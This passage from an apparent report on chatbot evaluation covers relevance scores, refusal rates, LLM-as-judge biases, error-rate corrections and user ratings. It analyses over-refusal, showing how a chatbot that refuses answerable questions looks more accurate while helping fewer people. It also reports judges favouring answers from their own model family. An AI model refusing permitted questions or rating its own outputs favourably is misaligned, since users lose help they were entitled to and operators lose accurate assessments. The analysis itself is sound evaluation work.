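| How much can a household earn? | (5, 0) | 0.60 |

The answer relevance is (1.00 + 0.96 + 0.60) / 3, or about 0.85.

The method also penalises incomplete answers. In an example from *Answer Relevancy*, in the Ragas manual, someone asks where France is and what its capital is. From the reply "France is in western Europe", a model would generate questions only about location, which match half of what the person asked. But the absolute score is hard to interpret. In another example from the manual, a correct and complete answer to when the first Super Bowl was scores 0.917. An operator who wants a cut-off has to read answers to find one, and do so again after changing the embedding model.

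### Two answers that differ in one number

The chatbot might instead tell the resident that the income limit is £36,000, and a household earning £34,000 would then apply and be turned down. A language model could generate the same three questions from this answer, because none of them contains the limit, and the answer relevance would again be 0.85. If one question did mention the figure, the score might change in the second decimal place.

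| Answer | Answer relevance | True? |
|---|---|---|
| "Households with an income below £31,000 a year can get the grant." | 0.85 | Yes |
| "Households with an income below £36,000 a year can get the grant." | 0.85 | No |

Comparing the question directly with each answer would not help, even with a perfect embedding model, because nothing in the question favours one limit over the other.

Real embedding models handle numbers poorly even when the question contains the necessary information. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in the investor's stake, 20% or 5%. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On four-digit whole numbers, their average was exactly 50%. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar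 Ways* (2026) offers a likely reason. In 19 of 24 models, similarity followed how numbers are written (£31,000 and £36,000 differ by one character) more closely than how large they are.

Es and colleagues state that their relevance measure ignores factuality, so an operator who wants to catch factual errors has to check the claims in an answer separately.

### What refusals do to the scores

A chatbot can also decline to answer. The answer rate is the share of questions it answers. A refusal is correct when the question is out of scope, meaning the chatbot's documents don't cover it. GDS treats "relevance and answer rate" as a single criterion for GOV.UK Chat. To meet it, the chatbot has to address the questions it can answer and handle the others properly.

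A chatbot that refuses more often can look more accurate while helping fewer people. In an invented example, two versions of the city's chatbot each get the same 1,000 questions, 900 answerable and 100 out of scope.

| | Eager version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 784 | 570 |
| Answerable: wrong | 116 | 30 |
| Answerable: refused | 0 | 300 |
| Out of scope: answered wrongly | 80 | 0 |
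| Out of scope: refused | 20 | 100 |
| **Answer rate** | **98%** | **60%** |
| **Accuracy of the answers given** | **80%** | **95%** |

The cautious version, which refuses more questions, is 15 percentage points more accurate, but it gives 214 fewer people a right answer and 166 fewer a wrong one. If a refusal does neither good nor harm, the cautious version is better whenever a wrong answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right one does good (214/166). Wrong answers probably do that much harm when people ask about drug doses, but probably not when they ask about library opening hours.

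Refusals, by contrast, lower the Ragas relevance score. Rehman and colleagues note that "I don't know" scores zero, whether or not refusing was correct. If every real answer scored 0.9, the eager version would average 0.88 and the cautious one 0.54. An operator who saw only these averages would conclude that the cautious version had started giving off-topic answers.

Some evaluators calculate accuracy over all questions, including those the model refuses to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, does this in its AA-Omniscience test, and by that definition the two versions score 78% and 57%. This removes the reward for refusing but encourages guessing, because a refusal earns no more than a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such grading is one reason models keep making things up.

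Also giving credit for correct refusals seems fairer, and would put the two versions at 80% and 67%, but the score then depends on how many questions are out of scope. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) scores systems this way on a 50-question test, and two of them refused 10% of the answerable questions while scoring at least 96%. That is possible only if no more than about 40% of the test questions were answerable. On live traffic where nearly every question is answerable, the same refusal rate would lower the score by almost 10 points. Reporting separate refusal rates for answerable and out-of-scope questions avoids this problem, but someone has to sort a sample of the questions first.

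The choice of denominator changed the apparent result of a real audit. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly asks ten leading chatbots about false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. The last two rows below are calculated from the report's figures.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
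| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not answer | 31% | 0% |
| Answered without repeating it | 51% | 65% |
| Same, as a share of answers given | 74% | 65% |

The chatbots got worse on the measures in the first and last rows and better on the one in the third. NewsGuard (2025) also reports a broader failure rate that includes refusals. That rate fell from 49% to 35%, so a chart of it alone would have shown a year of progress. But NewsGuard has good reason to lead with the doubling in falsehoods, because a refusal in 2024 was probably safer than a falsehood in 2025 for someone who would have looked elsewhere after being refused.

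### Partial answers and unclear questions

A chatbot can answer a question in full, answer part of it, ask what the user means, or refuse. GOV.UK Chat gives a partial answer when government guidance covers only part of what someone wants to know. If a relevance metric penalises incompleteness, such an answer will score lower even when the chatbot could not honestly have said more.

A better method is to break the question into parts and score each one. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how an annual competition for retrieval systems does this. The organisers split a broad request about sport and society into nine topics, such as athletes' pay and advances in equipment, and count how many an answer covers. An operator could also count how many parts the documents cover. An answer that deals with two parts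 out of three would then count as complete if the documents do not cover the third.

Relevance is harder to judge when a question is ambiguous, because the log shows what users typed but not what they meant. Suppose 100 people type "How do I renew my licence?", and 60 mean a driving licence, 30 a television licence and 10 a fishing licence. The chatbot always explains driving licences. A judge reading the log would probably mark all 100 answers relevant, but 40 of them are useless to the person who asked. Human raters reading the same log would make the same assumption, so they could agree perfectly with the judge while both scores were 40 percentage points too high.

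Asking "Which licence?" establishes what the user means but adds a step. If 15 of the 100 people give up at the question, 85 get the right instructions, compared with 60 without it. If 90 of them had meant a driving licence, answering at once would have been better. This comparison leaves out people who correct a wrong guess themselves, and counting them would favour answering at once. GDS has built a component that sorts incoming messages by intent, partly to help users ask clearer questions.

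Most relevance scores rate one reply at a time, so a clarifying question tends to score badly because it doesn't answer the user's request. Scoring the whole exchange avoids this. The user's reply to the question also adds the missing intent to the log, where a judge can use it.

### How well the scores match human raters

Es and colleagues tested their method, Ragas, on 50 questions, each with two answers from ChatGPT, one ordinary and one written to be incomplete. Ragas gave the higher score to the answer that people had judged more relevant 78% of the time. When ChatGPT was asked to score each answer from 0 to 10, its scores matched people's judgments 52% of the time, little better than chance. The two human raters agreed with each other about 90% of the time. With so few questions, the 78% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and the model used as the judge dates from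 2023.

Rehman and colleagues ran a newer test with 90 answers drawn from three documents: an anatomy textbook, a policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The automated relevance grade matched the human one for 80% to 90% of answers, depending on the document. But the raters gave full marks to all 60 answers about the textbook and the brief, so a program that always awarded full marks would have matched them perfectly there. On *Alice*, the raters found a few weak answers, but the automated grades were lower for different answers. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was −0.07.

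Live traffic may well resemble the textbook, with most answers on topic. If so, high overall agreement is almost no evidence that the score can detect the few off-topic answers. A more useful check is to collect answers that people have marked irrelevant and count how many the score flags.

Automated judges also disagree with people about individual documents. In the TREC competition, the best judge gave a passage the same grade as the human assessor only 34% of the time on a five-point scale, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.21. Another entry matched 32% of the time, with a kappa of 0. Yet when the organisers used a combination of judges to rank whole search systems, the order was close to the one based on human grades, because many of the errors cancel out over thousands of passages.

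Errors that are all in the same direction don't cancel out. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four small open models' judgments of whether passages were relevant with those of human assessors. The models rated between 19% and 45% of passages too high, and only 2% to 11% too low. They also tended to give a passage a lower rating after the researchers shortened it without changing its meaning. A ranking can still be correct despite such errors, as with OpenAI's web-searching grader. But if an operator switches to longer passages, measured document relevance may rise even though the search is no better.

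Brabant points out another problem with checking any of these scores against human ratings. A metric that measured only how easy each question is would correlate with those ratings, because easy questions get better answers, yet it would give every chatbot the same score. This flaw doesn't show up when only one chatbot is tested. To detect it, evaluators can run two versions on the same questions and check whether the metric gives higher scores to the answers that people prefer.

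## How far can an automated judge be trusted?

An automated judge can give a good estimate of a chatbot's overall error rate if people label a sample of the same conversations and the operator uses their labels to correct the judge's count. It is much less reliable on individual answers, and it seems weakest on errors that a similar model would also make.

### What goes into a judge's prompt

A judge's prompt usually contains the conversation, a description of what makes an answer good, and the verdicts the judge may return. It may also include an instruction to give reasons before the verdict. When monitoring a chatbot, the judge mostly grades one answer at a time. To compare two versions of a chatbot, an operator can show the judge an answer from each and ask which is better.

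Small changes to a judge's prompt can shift its verdicts substantially. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the example verdicts in the prompt of a judge that marked answers about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 86% of answers in one dataset and 83% in another, 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points more than human raters did. Examples skewed towards rejection had no matching effect in the opposite direction. A team that fills its prompt with examples of good answers may therefore get a lenient judge.

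Better prompts help some models agree with people more often. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on 400 pairs of answers for which people had recorded a preference. The most successful design gave the judge a five-part marking scheme and asked it to reason step by step. It also ran each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite order, and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. This raised agreement with people by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, to about 70% for both. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gains were small enough to be due to chance.

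### Why 90% agreement can mean little

To validate a judge, people label a set of answers as right or wrong, the judge marks the same answers, and the operator compares the two sets of labels. As with relevance scores, the share of answers on which they agree can be high even when the judge misses most errors.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges that Meta tried on 1,000 chatbot responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule.

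| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| Harmless responses flagged, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Agreement with the labels | 85% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Judge B agrees with the labels more often than Judge A, but it misses 36 violations, while Judge A misses 20. A program that never flagged anything would agree with the labels 92% of the time, more often than either judge. Kappa adjusts agreement for chance, but it doesn't solve this problem because it also changes with how common violations are.

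Sensitivity (the share of wrong answers a judge flags) and specificity (the share of right answers it leaves unflagged) don't depend on how common errors are. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by a combination of the two, Youden's *J*:

*J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect judge has a *J* of 1, and a judge that flags at random has a *J* of 0. The difference a judge measures between two chatbots is the true difference multiplied by *J*. If one chatbot breaks the rules 10 percentage points more often than another, Judge A (*J* = 0.61) will show a gap of about 6 points and Judge B (*J* = 0.49) a gap of about 5. But *J* counts both kinds of mistake equally. An operator that blocks every flagged response might prefer Judge B because it flags half as many harmless ones.

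An automated judge can agree with human labels most of the time and still miss most of the bad answers. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check feedback that other models had written on students' faulty programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those two rates would agree with the human labels 91% of the time while accepting three-quarters of the invalid feedback. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

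A judge can also detect an error that never reaches the operator. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, reviewed 100 test conversations with a company's food-ordering chatbot. The automated check flagged none of them, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge recorded a suspected bug in 125. But its marking scheme had no category for errors in the customer's cart or in confirming an order, so it filed nearly all of those under "brand voice". The pass/fail check did not use the judge's scores and failed conversations only for crashes or breaches of a few fixed rules. Validating the judge alone would have missed this, so an operator should also trace some known errors through to the dashboard.

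### Position, length and family

A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first or second. Recent models do this less. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that five judges from 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. However, in Yang, Hou and Yang's *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on deliberately tricky pairs when the order was swapped. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 pairs of summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order, and in 87% of them the model chose whichever summary came second.

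Running each comparison in both orders exposes the problem and identifies doubtful verdicts. For the four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that stayed the same in both orders matched the reference answer 60% to 69% of the time. Verdicts that changed matched it 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance.

Length bias varies among judge models. Soumik padded answers to nearly three times their length without adding content, then measured bias as the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. The scores ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3 to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly favored the shorter version. Formatting had a larger effect. When two answers differed only in whether they used headings and bullet points, four of the five judges chose the formatted one 73% to 97% of the time, while two human raters chose it 57% of the time.

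Judges also tend to favour answers from their own model family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that this shifted scores on HealthBench, the test of medical answers, by up to 10 points out of 100. GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more than a panel of judges from several companies did. Detailed marking schemes don't remove the bias. Even on criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains a comma, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed answer if they had written it. On HealthBench, the bias affected criteria about accuracy less than criteria about communication.

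Asking the same judge several times helps little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Yang and colleagues took the majority of five votes from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Combining different models works better if a few votes against an answer are enough to reject it. Jain and colleagues combined 14 judges, which caught 19% of invalid feedback by majority vote and 31% when any four votes were enough to reject it.

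Operators who want to judge every conversation may use typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. Lukassen and colleagues found them 37 times cheaper than the 2026 judges, but more biased. Rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

### Errors that the judge could not fix either

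Swapping the order of the answers and using judges from several model families won't help with an error that every available judge misses. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) looks for such errors by comparing answers informed by a user's complaint with answers that were not.

They started with 500 hard questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and answers from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty copies of each answer, with one kind of error in each:

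- It swapped a cause and its effect.
- It removed a crucial detail, such as the condition that limits a database command to inactive accounts, so that the command would delete every account.
- It replaced a name or number with a related but wrong one.
- It reversed a piece of logic, for example by changing "true" to "false".

It also wrote a short complaint a user might send, including how to fix the error. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised every faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. The researchers repeated the revisions on 1,000 real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer.

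With the complaints, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the planted errors, compared with 86.3% without them, and Qwen3-8B fixed 80.8%, compared with 49.2%. The complaints also raised Gemini's rate on the real conversations from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%.

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged, without seeing the complaint, which of the two revisions was better. The most informative pairs are those in which only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, because a good judge should nearly always prefer that revision.

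| Revising model | Errors | Pairs | Judge chose the fixed answer | Judge chose the unfixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Planted | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% |

The judge could detect the planted errors when almost nothing else differed. It chose o3's original answer over a faulty copy at least 97% of the time. But two revisions differ in many other ways. Those made without the complaint contained more stylistic changes and fewer substantive ones than those made with it, and the judge seems to have favoured the more polished style.

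Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a model that can't fix an error unaided is also likely to overlook it when judging. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's pairs of revisions. Gemini chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time on questions where it had fixed the planted error by itself, and 72.2% of the time where it had needed the complaint to do so. The gap fits their hypothesis, but it also fits a simpler one, that some errors are hard for any model to spot. To tell the two apart, researchers would need equally capable judges with different weaknesses.

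The figures for real conversations are less reliable than those for planted errors. An automated judge, which did see the complaint, labelled which revisions had fixed the problem. When people checked a sample of its labels, the kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for 63 real cases. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall on one side, so 0.24 may exaggerate the disagreement, but many of the labels could still be wrong. Random labelling mistakes would pull a perfect judge's score down towards 50%, but only systematic ones could pull it down to 34%. If a user insisted on a false correction, for example, the revision that obeyed would be labelled as fixed, and the judge being tested would be right to reject it. Nobody checked that judge's choices between revisions by hand, because the annotators found the long, technical answers too hard to compare.

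The same judge was right 81% of the time on planted errors that a small model had left in place, but 55% of the time on those left by a model closer to the judge's own ability. A test set of easy, artificial errors will make a judge look more sensitive than it is on live traffic, where the errors are ones that a capable chatbot failed to avoid. Operators should therefore validate a judge on a set that includes mistakes their own chatbot has made.

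### Giving the judge the right answer

A judge that has the correct answer in its prompt only has to compare the chatbot's answer with it, which is far easier than judging without it. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), such a judge agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of answers to factual questions. This method suits offline evaluation, but for live traffic someone has to supply the correct answers first.

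An automated judge may not use a reference answer even when its prompt includes one. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the correct answers in judges' prompts with different ones and found that the judges tended to rely on what they had learned in training when the two conflicted. This could matter whenever a fact changes. If a judge's training data gave the price of a council parking permit as £60, the judge might accept a chatbot's answer of £60 even though the reference in its prompt gives £85.

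The judge can also answer the question itself and use that answer as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this improved verdicts when the judge's answer was right and worsened them when it was wrong. The method therefore offers little protection against errors that the judge and the chatbot share. Web search brings in outside information, but OpenAI's web-searching grader still disagreed with people on a quarter of claims.

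### Correcting the count for 100,000 answers

A judge that makes many mistakes on individual answers can still help estimate how many answers are wrong, if the operator knows how often it passes wrong answers and how often it flags correct ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers in a month, 6% of them wrong, and its judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 (it flags 70% of wrong answers) and a specificity of 0.95 (it passes 95% of correct ones).

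| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 4,200 | 1,800 | 6,000 |
| Right answers | 4,700 | 89,300 | 94,000 |
| Total | 8,900 | 91,100 | 100,000 |

The operator sees only the bottom row. A dashboard that reported the flagged share as the error rate would show 8.9%, nearly one and a half times the true rate. More than half of the flagged answers are correct, and the judge misses 1,800 wrong ones.

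The flagged answers are a mixture of errors caught and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.089 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.039 / 0.65 = 0.06, which recovers the 6%. Anyone who takes the inputs from a paper should check its definitions first. For example, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses "sensitivity" for the share of right answers that the judge accepts.

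When errors are rare, the estimated error rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. Here 94,000 answers are right, so a one-point change in the false-alarm rate adds or removes 940 flags. If the operator took specificity to be 0.96 when it was really 0.95, the formula would give an error rate of 7.4% instead of 6%. Sensitivity would have to be off by more than ten points to change the estimate as much.

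The formula also divides by *J*, so a poor judge magnifies every mistake in the inputs. With a *J* of 0.65, an error in the numerator grows by about half. A sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.96 give a *J* of 0.21, and the same error then grows almost fivefold. If the judge flags nothing, as in Zhang and colleagues' 100 conversations, no correction can recover the error rate.

In practice, operators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from labelled answers, and they often have few of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether reviews of scientific papers made similar points. The researchers estimated its sensitivity from 70 labelled pairs (61 correct, or 0.871) and its specificity from 94 (91 correct, or 0.968), then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. They repeatedly resampled the data so that their margins of error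 included the uncertainty in both estimates, which is good practice.

The uncertainty can be large enough to make the judge pointless. If people label a random 1,000 of the 100,000 answers and the operator uses those labels to estimate sensitivity and specificity, the corrected error rate has a margin of about 2.3 percentage points either way. Counting the wrong answers among the 1,000 gives a margin of 1.5 points. Lee and colleagues found the same with real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers. For all seven judges they tested, using the labels for a direct human estimate would have been more precise. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, the corrected judge did better. The Rogan-Gladen formula is most useful when an operator already has labels from an earlier period and can't afford new ones.

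### Getting more from a small set of human labels

Other ways of combining the judge with the same 1,000 labels do beat human counting. In stratified random review, people label a random sample of the flagged answers and a separate random sample of the unflagged ones. The operator then weights each result by the size of its group:

error rate = flagged share × share of flagged answers that are wrong + unflagged share × share of unflagged answers that are wrong

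Suppose reviewers label 500 flagged answers and 500 unflagged ones, and find 236 wrong in the first group and 10 in the second. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all answers gives an estimated overall error rate of 0.089 × 0.472 + 0.911 × 0.020, or 6.0%, with a margin of about 1.2 percentage points. A single random sample would need over 1,500 labels to be as precise.

The best split for review here is about 260 flagged answers and 740 unflagged ones, because each mistake found in the unflagged sample represents many more in the traffic. Most of the errors are in flagged answers, but reviewing only those would miss the 1.8% of answers that are wrong and unflagged, and find only the 4.2% that are wrong and flagged.

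Prediction-powered inference starts instead from one random sample and adjusts the human result for how unusual that sample was. If the judge flags more of the sample than of the traffic as a whole, the sample probably contains too many wrong answers:

error rate = human rate in sample + *λ* × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in sample)

In the original version, *λ* is 1. A later version, PPI++, sets *λ* to minimize the margin of error. Suppose that in a random sample of 1,000 answers, people find 65 wrong and the judge flags 99. The judge flagged 8.9% of all the answers, so the sample has about ten more flags than expected. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 6.5% − 1.0%, or 5.5%. That correction is too large, because only about half of flagged answers are wrong. The best *λ* here is about 0.45, which gives 6.05%.

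| Method, with 1,000 human labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±2.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, *λ* = 1 | ±1.6 points |
| People only | ±1.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, *λ* = 0.45 | ±1.2 points |
| Stratified review, 500 from each group | ±1.2 points |
| Stratified review, 260 flagged and 740 unflagged | ±1.1 points |

Prediction-powered inference also works with scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and it does not need a very good judge. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applied it to GPT-5.2's choices between pairs of answers, which matched people's choices in only 68% of about 55,000 cases. A weak judge adds little precision, but a well-chosen *λ* limits any harm it does.

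Both methods require random samples. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work on prediction-powered inference assumes that earlier results don't influence which items people label next. Reviewers break that assumption if they find several errors about visas and then look for more, although newer versions of the method can allow for this.

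These corrections also assume that the human labels are right. If a reviewer checks the chatbot's £60 price for a parking permit against the council's outdated page and marks it correct, the corrected error rate won't count the mistake, and the margin of error won't account for it.

### When the judge, the chatbot or the questions change

Operators often keep using old labels because new ones are expensive. Rogan-Gladen then depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity staying the same. Stratified review needs a stable share of wrong answers among flagged answers and among unflagged ones, and prediction-powered inference needs a stable average difference between the judge's verdicts and people's. The table applies this month's labels to several scenarios for next month. Prediction-powered inference with *λ* = 0.45 gives the same results as stratified review.

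| What happens next month | True error rate | Judge flags | Rogan-Gladen | Stratified review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 6% | 8.9% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| The same kinds of error become twice as common | 12% | 12.8% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| Errors become harder to spot (sensitivity 0.40) | 6% | 7.1% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| A new judge raises more false alarms (specificity 0.90) | 6% | 13.6% | 13.2% | 8.1% |

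Rogan-Gladen is the only method that estimates the doubling correctly. Lee and colleagues found the same in simulations where the error rate changed but the judge did not. However, it is the least accurate method in the last two rows. In the third row, an operator using it would report that errors had almost halved when they had only become more convincing.

That can easily happen when a new model replaces the old one behind a chatbot, so the new model's answers need new labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a *J* of 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3, an older model in its own family. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with labels for only one model's answers made the better model appear worse, with a margin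 of error that seemed to rule out a mistake.

Changing the judge takes less work. The old labels describe the answers, so the operator can run the new judge on the same answers and calculate its sensitivity and specificity. This check is worth repeating after every update, because a newer judge isn't always better. Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of MiniMax's models as judges and found no reliable improvement from one to the next.

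A change in what people ask can have the same effect as a change in the judge. Suppose a council's judge catches 80% of wrong answers about bin collections but only 40% of those about planning permission. If three quarters of the errors concern bins, its overall sensitivity is 0.70. If a new planning law reverses the proportions, sensitivity falls to 0.50, and the Rogan-Gladen formula, still using 0.70, gives an estimate of 4.2% when the true error rate is 6%. The council could estimate the rate separately for each topic if it had enough labels for each.

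Having people label a random sample of each month's answers avoids most of these problems. Stratified review and prediction-powered inference then remain valid even if the judge, the chatbot or the questions change, and a worse judge only widens the margin of error.

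## What do ratings and user behaviour measure?

Ratings show how satisfied users were, but only those who chose to rate. Behaviour shows what users did next, but not why. To estimate how many users were satisfied overall from either measure, an operator needs to know how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to react. Software can also estimate satisfaction in unrated conversations, but mainly when the user's later messages show a reaction.

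### What each signal could mean

Users send explicit signals on purpose. A thumbs up or down usually applies to a single answer, and a score after the chat applies to the whole conversation. A survey sent days later can also cover what happened when users acted on the advice, if they reply. Implicit signals are by-products of using the chatbot, such as rephrasing a question, copying an answer or leaving.

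Any of these signals can follow a good answer or a bad one. For example, a passenger might ask an airline's chatbot how to claim compensation for a cancelled flight.

| What the operator sees | If the chatbot did well | If it did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | The instructions were right and clear | It promised money that the airline does not owe |
| Thumbs down | It correctly said that no money is due | It linked to the wrong form |
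| High score after the chat | The whole conversation went smoothly | People who gave up never reached the score screen |
| Low survey score a week later | The passenger is still angry about the flight | The claim failed because of the chatbot's advice |
| Rephrasing | The passenger wants the same help with another flight | The answer missed the point |
| Correcting | The passenger had typed the wrong flight number | The chatbot misread the right one |
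| Thanking | The problem is solved | The passenger is being polite before phoning instead |
| Copying the answer | It goes into the claim form | It goes into another chatbot for checking |
| Leaving | The passenger has gone to file the claim | The passenger has given up |
| Asking for a person | The chatbot explained that only staff can approve the claim | The chatbot could not help |
| Returning the next day | The passenger found it useful and has a new question | The form rejected the claim |

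Combining signals helps show whether users got what they came for. A passenger who leaves after opening the claim form probably did, but someone who leaves after asking the same question three times probably didn't.

Conversation length is just as ambiguous. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied Cider Chat, a programming assistant that Google built for its own staff. Conversations averaged about 10 turns when developers sounded unhappy, 6 when they sounded happy and 4 when they sounded neutral. An operator might conclude from this that short conversations are good.

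Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, reached the opposite conclusion about OpenHands, a software agent that writes and fixes code. Users sent 32% fewer messages when the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 than when it ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They also rated the GPT-5 version lower, so Chen and colleagues inferred that people were giving up earlier. Without the ratings, an operator could have concluded that GPT-5 finished the job sooner.

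Whether users return is also a weak signal of satisfaction. In Nam and colleagues' data, the correlation between a developer's tone in the first four weeks and whether they used Cider Chat in the next four was 0.15.

### How many people rate, and which ones

Few people rate live systems. Over nine weeks in 2025, the 372 developers in Nam and colleagues' sample rated 0.6% of Cider Chat's turns, and rated at least one turn in 2% of their conversations. OpenHands prompts users for a rating of one to five stars every time the agent finishes a task, and Chen and colleagues got ratings for about 5% of roughly 36,000 sessions. People respond far more when they have agreed to take part in a study. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports 96 feedback forms for 111 conversations (86.5%), but from only 11 participants.

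Satisfied and dissatisfied people may not be equally likely to rate, which could bias the average rating. A low response rate would do little harm if the people who rated were a random sample. At a rate of 2%, a service with a million conversations a month would still get 20,000 ratings, which is plenty for a precise average.

Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot and 80% of them are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users and 4% of the dissatisfied users leave a rating, the chatbot gets 800 thumbs up (80,000 × 1%) and 800 thumbs down (20,000 × 4%). The dashboard shows 50% approval, 30 percentage points below the true satisfaction rate. Having ten times as many users would narrow the margin of error, but the dashboard would still show 50%.

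In general, if a share *s* of users is satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied people rate at rates *r*ₛ and *r*_d,

approval = *s* *r*ₛ / (*s* *r*ₛ + (1 − *s*) *r*_d)

The correction is simpler in odds, meaning the number of satisfied people for each dissatisfied one:

true odds = odds among raters × (*r*_d / *r*ₛ)

Here the odds among raters are 1 and the ratio of response rates is 4, so the true odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. The difficulty is that the dashboard doesn't reveal the ratio. Very different levels of satisfaction can produce exactly the same ratings:

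| Share satisfied | Satisfied people who rate | Dissatisfied people who rate | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4% | 800 | 800 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 800 | 800 |
| 20% | 4% | 1% | 800 | 800 |

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cite a deployed system with 34% approval and an estimated true quality of 83%. The 83% figure comes from their own earlier filing. If differences in response rates alone caused the gap, dissatisfied users must have been about nine and a half times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating.

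The two Cisco researchers also tested corrections on a public dataset with simulated ratings. Their method sorts conversations by topic, estimates satisfaction within each topic, and weights the estimates by each topic's share of all conversations, rated or not. With rough advance information about response rates, its estimates were off by 4 to 13 points, compared with 25 to 43 for raw approval. Without that information, similar methods were off by 22 to 33 points.

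Morandi and Viswanathan write that operators can learn what they need to know from the feedback, using how often users give a thumbs up and how far thumbs down outnumber thumbs up. This seems too optimistic, since both figures are identical in all three rows of the table. An operator needs information from outside the rating buttons. It could, for example, ask a small random sample of users whether they were satisfied, follow up until most have replied, and then check which of them had also used the buttons.

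Dissatisfied people are not always more likely to leave a rating. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, reports that 73% to 76% of thumbs ratings in October and November 2024 were positive, and describes the raters as self-selected. A 75% approval rate would mean that 92% of all users were satisfied if dissatisfied people were four times as likely to rate, but 60% if satisfied people were twice as likely to.

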